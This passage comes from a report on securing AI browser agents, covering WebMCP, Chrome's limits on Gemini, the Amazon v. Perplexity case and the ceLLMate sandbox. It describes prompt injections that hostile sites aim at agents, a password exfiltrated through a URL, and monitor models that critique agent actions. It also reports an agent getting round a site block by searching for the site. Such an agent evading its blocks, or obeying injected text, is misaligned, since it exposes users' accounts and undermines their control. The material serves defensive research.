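The fixed "outer envelope" proposed at the session would limit the sites where an agent could act, and could also control where it pastes data and uses autofill for forms, passwords and credit cards. A browser could then refuse to fill in a bank password while the agent was handling a calendar invitation. The browser could enforce this directly for its own password manager, but an extension such as 1Password would need some indication that an agent had requested the fill.

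A participant in the discussion who works on the Model Context Protocol said that some headless browsers ask users to put their master password in a configuration file for the agent. The participant preferred that the protocol supply credentials without involving the agent.

#### How sites could exploit the signals

Some proposals relied on websites, for instance to label sensitive parts of a page or ask the browser to bring in the user. One participant warned that a hostile site could abuse a control that brings in the user, and later wrote that "the site is the adversary".

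Participants disagreed more about labels for sensitive content. One thought the labels would help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker can find something worth stealing without a label, while a defender has to protect everything. Another replied that a browser cannot tell an honest site's labels from a malicious site's. A dishonest shop could mark the button with the real price as unsafe and offer agents a "safe" button with a higher price.

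Signaling an agent's presence to websites would also help hostile sites show prompt injections only to agents, as Lugoloobi and colleagues feared. Signaling only to extensions would reduce this risk, although a site might still detect the agent by noticing that a password manager's menu had disappeared from its page.

#### Harm within the limits

One participant had objected that a shop could steer an agent toward an overpriced product even within fixed limits. The same participant argued that agents could be more vulnerable to this than people. Sales techniques affect people differently, but many users share the same agent, so a trick that works on it once could affect all of them.

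The participant who had proposed the outer envelope agreed, but considered this a different and less frightening problem than a shop reading the user's email. That ranking seems reasonable. A list of permitted sites can keep an agent out of email during a shopping task, but it can't be used to judge whether a sweater is worth its price.

#### Worse treatment for agents

Sites may also have reasons to treat agents badly. A participant who spoke for publishers asked why a site would not charge agents different prices, and wrote that publishers have an incentive to give people with agents "a bad experience". If browsers reliably labeled every agent, people who use agents could pay more or lose access to some pages.

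A browser that hid content labeled "sensitive data" from agents could be especially unfair to people who use an agent because of a disability, since the agent couldn't read that content aloud. Thomas Steiner noted that an accessibility agent might have to ignore the label to do what its user asked.

### WebMCP: named functions for agents

An agent that uses a page through clicks has to work out what each button does, and InfoQ (2026) notes that a change in layout or a late-loading advertisement can break the process. WebMCP is a proposed browser interface through which a site can offer agents named functions, called tools. In *WebMCP API Proposal*, Walderman, Nolan and colleagues (2025), who work at Microsoft and Google, use the example of a stamp database. It works as follows:

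1. The site registers a tool called "add-stamp" with the browser and lists the information it needs, such as the stamp's name and year.
2. The agent asks the browser to call the tool with particular values.
3. The site's own JavaScript adds the stamp and updates the page.
4. The site sends back a result, which the browser passes to the agent.

Each call goes through the browser, so the browser can identify it as coming from an agent. The original proposal also let a tool request the user's confirmation. In one example, a shopping tool shows an "OK"/"Cancel" dialog before buying a product, though some agents might press "OK" themselves.

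WebMCP is still experimental and not a W3C standard. Google (2026) offers it from Chrome 149 as an origin trial, in which websites sign up to test a new feature. An early draft, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, defines a "browser's agent" to include one hosted through an extension, so the design is not limited to agents built by browser makers. Agile Brand Guide dates the current draft to August 26, 2026.

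#### The mark on form submissions

A site can also turn an ordinary HTML form into a tool by adding a name and a description. *Declarative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) explains that when an agent uses the tool, Chrome moves to the form and fills in the agent's values. The user has to press the submit button unless the site has enabled automatic submission. If an agent triggers the submission, Chrome sets `agentInvoked` to true on the submit event. Chrome also sends a `toolactivated` event after filling the fields, and outlines the form so the user can see which one the agent is using.

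Klepper and Beaufort describe these marks as features for websites and do not mention extensions. An extension's content script can normally listen for the same events as the page, so it should be able to read `agentInvoked` much as it reads `isTrusted`.

Even so, the mark would be of little use to a password manager, which has to decide whether to fill in a form before anyone submits it. The Angular Team, which develops a web framework, found that `agentInvoked` does not reveal an agent that fills in a form and leaves the user to submit it. The team also reported that `toolactivated` fired after submission, which conflicts with Google's description. If it does fire then, this event would also come too late.

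The marks also appear to cover only WebMCP tools. If an agent clicked the form's button as a person would, instead of using the tool, the site would probably receive an ordinary submission.

A sign-in form would be a poor candidate for a tool because the agent has to supply the value for each field, so the AI model would need to know the password. Agentic autofill is meant to prevent that. Chromium's *Intent to Prototype* (2026), posted in January, describes a separate Google idea for sign-in called the Agentic Login Toolkit, a set of labels that would help agentic browsers recognize a site's login process. The announcement describes no way for the site or a password manager to tell that an agent is signing in, and it gives no release date.

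#### An identity for each agent

In August 2026, W3C's architecture, privacy and security groups were still reviewing WebMCP. Farolino, who works on WebMCP, wrote that the main objection in the architecture group was that agents could use ordinary pages if sites described their buttons and forms better in HTML. The group had not yet taken a formal position. Its decision could affect how easily a browser can mark an agent's actions, because a WebMCP call is distinct from an ordinary click.

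`agentInvoked` shows that an agent acted but not which one. According to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), Yoav Weiss suggested that sites might need something like a user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify itself, so that developers know which agents to test with. Di Maio (2026) reported in February that the WebMCP group had agreed to document requirements for an "agent allowlist", which businesses could use to control which agents may call which tools. The allowlist would need identification that an agent could not copy, because any program can send another program's user-agent string.

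### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity over an agent that would not identify itself. Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognize and block Comet's assistant. Amazon filed suit in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. A district court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026. It found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if customers had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On August 4, the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the injunction. It held that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses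 Amazon, because the customer's browser sends the requests and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. The ruling survived Amazon's latest challenge on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month, Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reported that Amazon had amended its complaint to accuse Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. Amazon also blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store. The appeals court has not decided whether an agent must identify itself. Its ruling depends on how Comet sends requests, and it left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service.

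### Chrome's limits on its own agent

A browser can limit its own agent without identifying it to anyone else. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the limits Google designed for Gemini before releasing Auto Browse.

#### Limits on sites

Suppose a user asks Gemini to collect ingredients from a recipe site and add them to a shopping cart. In Google's full design, a gating function selects the relevant origins. The recipe site could go on a read-only list and the shop on a list of origins where Gemini may also click and type. Chrome would not show Gemini an embedded advertisement from an unlisted origin, and Gemini could not open the user's email. The gating function does not read web content, so text on a page cannot directly cause it to add another site.

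The first version tracked only the origins where Gemini could act. This may be why Gemini could read an embedded page from another origin, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner found about two months later.

Chrome also checks web addresses written by the model and allows only known, public ones. The check is aimed at how Comet sent out the vault password, since an address containing someone's password should not be publicly known. Gemini could still type a secret into a form on a site where it had permission to act. SOPGuard checks for that kind of transfer.

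Iqbal found that the plan to hide unrelated embedded pages would miss some third-party content. Many sites run scripts from other companies, and these scripts can write advertisements or other content directly into the main page, where the browser treats it as the site's own. On 1,270 real pages, 58.7 percent of third-party elements entered the main page this way.

Iqbal's alternative, INTACT, records which script created or changed each element. It shows the AI model one element at a time, so text in an advertisement cannot influence a decision about the checkout button. On 1,091 pages with planted attacks, 12.8 percent of the attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1 percent for a conventional planner. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could at most produce a request for the user's consent. INTACT disrupted 3.7 percent of ordinary tasks. It handles one page at a time,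 so it does not address attacks that develop over several pages.

#### A second model

After Gemini's main model proposes an action, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic decides whether the action fits the user's request. If it doesn't, the main model has to propose a different action, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

The critic receives a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered web content. This should make it harder to mislead than the guardrail Lee and colleagues tested, which read the agent's reasons for each action. But the critic also has less information. If a user authorizes access to one billing account and the page requests access to another with a similar name, the critic can catch the mistake only if the description includes the account name.

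A third model scans each page for prompt injections while the agent works. Parker gives no success rates for these defenses. Google has offered up to $20,000 to researchers who can break the system's security boundaries.

#### Sign-in with saved passwords

Chrome asks the user to confirm before it signs in to a site with a login from Google Password Manager, and the AI model has no direct access to the saved passwords. The user also has to approve visits to listed sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services. For purchases and messages, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause" for permission or ask the user to finish the step.

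The sign-in rule does not help if the user is already signed in. It also covers only Google's password manager, and Parker describes no way for another company's extension to detect that Gemini is acting.

### Signed-out modes, separate profiles and ceLLMate

Google's design lets the agent use the user's existing sessions but restricts where it can use them. A signed-out mode or a separate browser profile instead starts the agent with fewer sessions. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sessions but checks each request the agent's browser sends.

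| Approach | What separates the agent from the user | What the agent can use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-out mode | The browser withholds the user's cookies | Public pages | Tasks that need an account require a new sign-in |
| Separate profile | The agent works in a profile of its own | Accounts and extensions added to that profile | Signed-in accounts build up over time |
| Chrome's design | Chrome runs the agent and checks its actions | The user's sessions on relevant sites | A model has to judge which sites are relevant |
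| ceLLMate | The agent has its own browser session | Permitted actions on permitted sites | Websites have to describe their actions |

#### Starting with fewer accounts

A signed-out mode, such as the one Atlas offered, is too restrictive for tasks that need an account. A participant in the W3C session suggested a compromise in which the user would approve access to Gmail, for example, at the start of a task, and then "everything else is logged out."

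Withholding cookies might not have protected the 1Password vault, because the extension could sign the browser in without them. So an agent's signed-out tabs would also need to run without the password manager's extension, or with it locked.

A separate profile avoids this problem because the user could leave out the password manager or connect it to a vault with only the logins the agent needs. No software has to detect the agent, as long as the user does not also browse in that profile. A prompt injection could still make the agent misuse any account the user had added there, and websites would still treat the agent as the account's owner.

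#### Checking requests instead of clicks

Meng and colleagues wanted a sandbox that would let an agent use an account for some purposes but not others. Rules about clicks help little, because clicking the same spot on the screen might open an email on one page and delete one on another. Blocking one way of reaching a site does not work well either. When the researchers stopped Browser Use from opening Hacker News directly, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

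Most clicks that change something on a website cause the browser to send a request, and the request is easier to interpret. ceLLMate, a Chrome extension, uses it as follows:

1. A website publishes an "agent sitemap", which lists its requests and what they do. For example, one request to Amazon means "PlaceOrder".
2. The website or another trusted party writes rules for these actions, such as allowing an order of up to a chosen amount.
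3. An AI model selects the rules for the user's task. It sees the task and the available rules but no web pages. The user then reviews its choice.
4. ceLLMate checks every request from the agent's browser session. It blocks requests to unrelated sites, as well as actions that the rules do not allow.

An agent with a limit of $50 per order could still place two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also restrict the number of orders. ceLLMate resembles Hossen's authority envelope, but it runs the check in the browser, so the website does not need to recognize the agent.

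If ceLLMate had been running during the attack on the 1Password vault, it would probably have blocked both 1Password.com and the attacker's server, since neither was related to accepting a meeting.

#### What the researchers measured

The researchers tested ceLLMate on GitLab, a website for managing software projects. The user's task was to comment on or upvote an issue, so the rules allowed the agent only to read and write issues. The researchers then ran 12 scripts that attempted actions such as deleting a project or adding the attacker as a collaborator, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. The scripts did not have to persuade an AI model, so the test covered the case where an injection had already taken over the agent completely.

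Every attack in the test required a prohibited action. ceLLMate does not check how an agent uses a permitted action, so an attacker could still get the agent to post private information in a comment.

In a separate test with 209 shopping, travel and software tasks, three AI models each chose the correct rules for more than 94 percent of the tasks in every category. They were less consistent when a shopping rule also needed a value such as a price limit, getting 26 to 31 of 32 tasks right. In one case, a model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart and chose a rule for adding items to the cart.

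ceLLMate added little delay. A series of 11 navigation steps on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it and between 14.94 and 16.02 seconds with it, an increase of 7.25 to 15 percent. The delay grew with the number of entries in the sitemap.

#### What ceLLMate needs from others

The biggest obstacle is that websites would have to publish and maintain the sitemaps. For the test, the researchers wrote one for GitLab by hand, covering 51 of its functions. ceLLMate does not protect against actions that a sitemap leaves out. Meng and colleagues noted that a browser could apply similar rules to named tools if sites offered them, but they did not expect many sites to offer them soon. WebMCP may make this easier if it moves beyond its trial.

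ceLLMate also cannot interpret messages sent over WebSockets, a type of connection that many sites use for live updates. Another extension could interfere with its checks, and the researchers assume that the agent cannot use developer tools. An agentic extension with permission to use the debugging interface may not meet that condition.

The ceLLMate sandbox works most naturally when the agent has its own browser session, because the sandbox can then apply its rules to every request. In a tab shared by the user and the agent, it would also restrict the user unless the browser could identify which requests the agent had caused.
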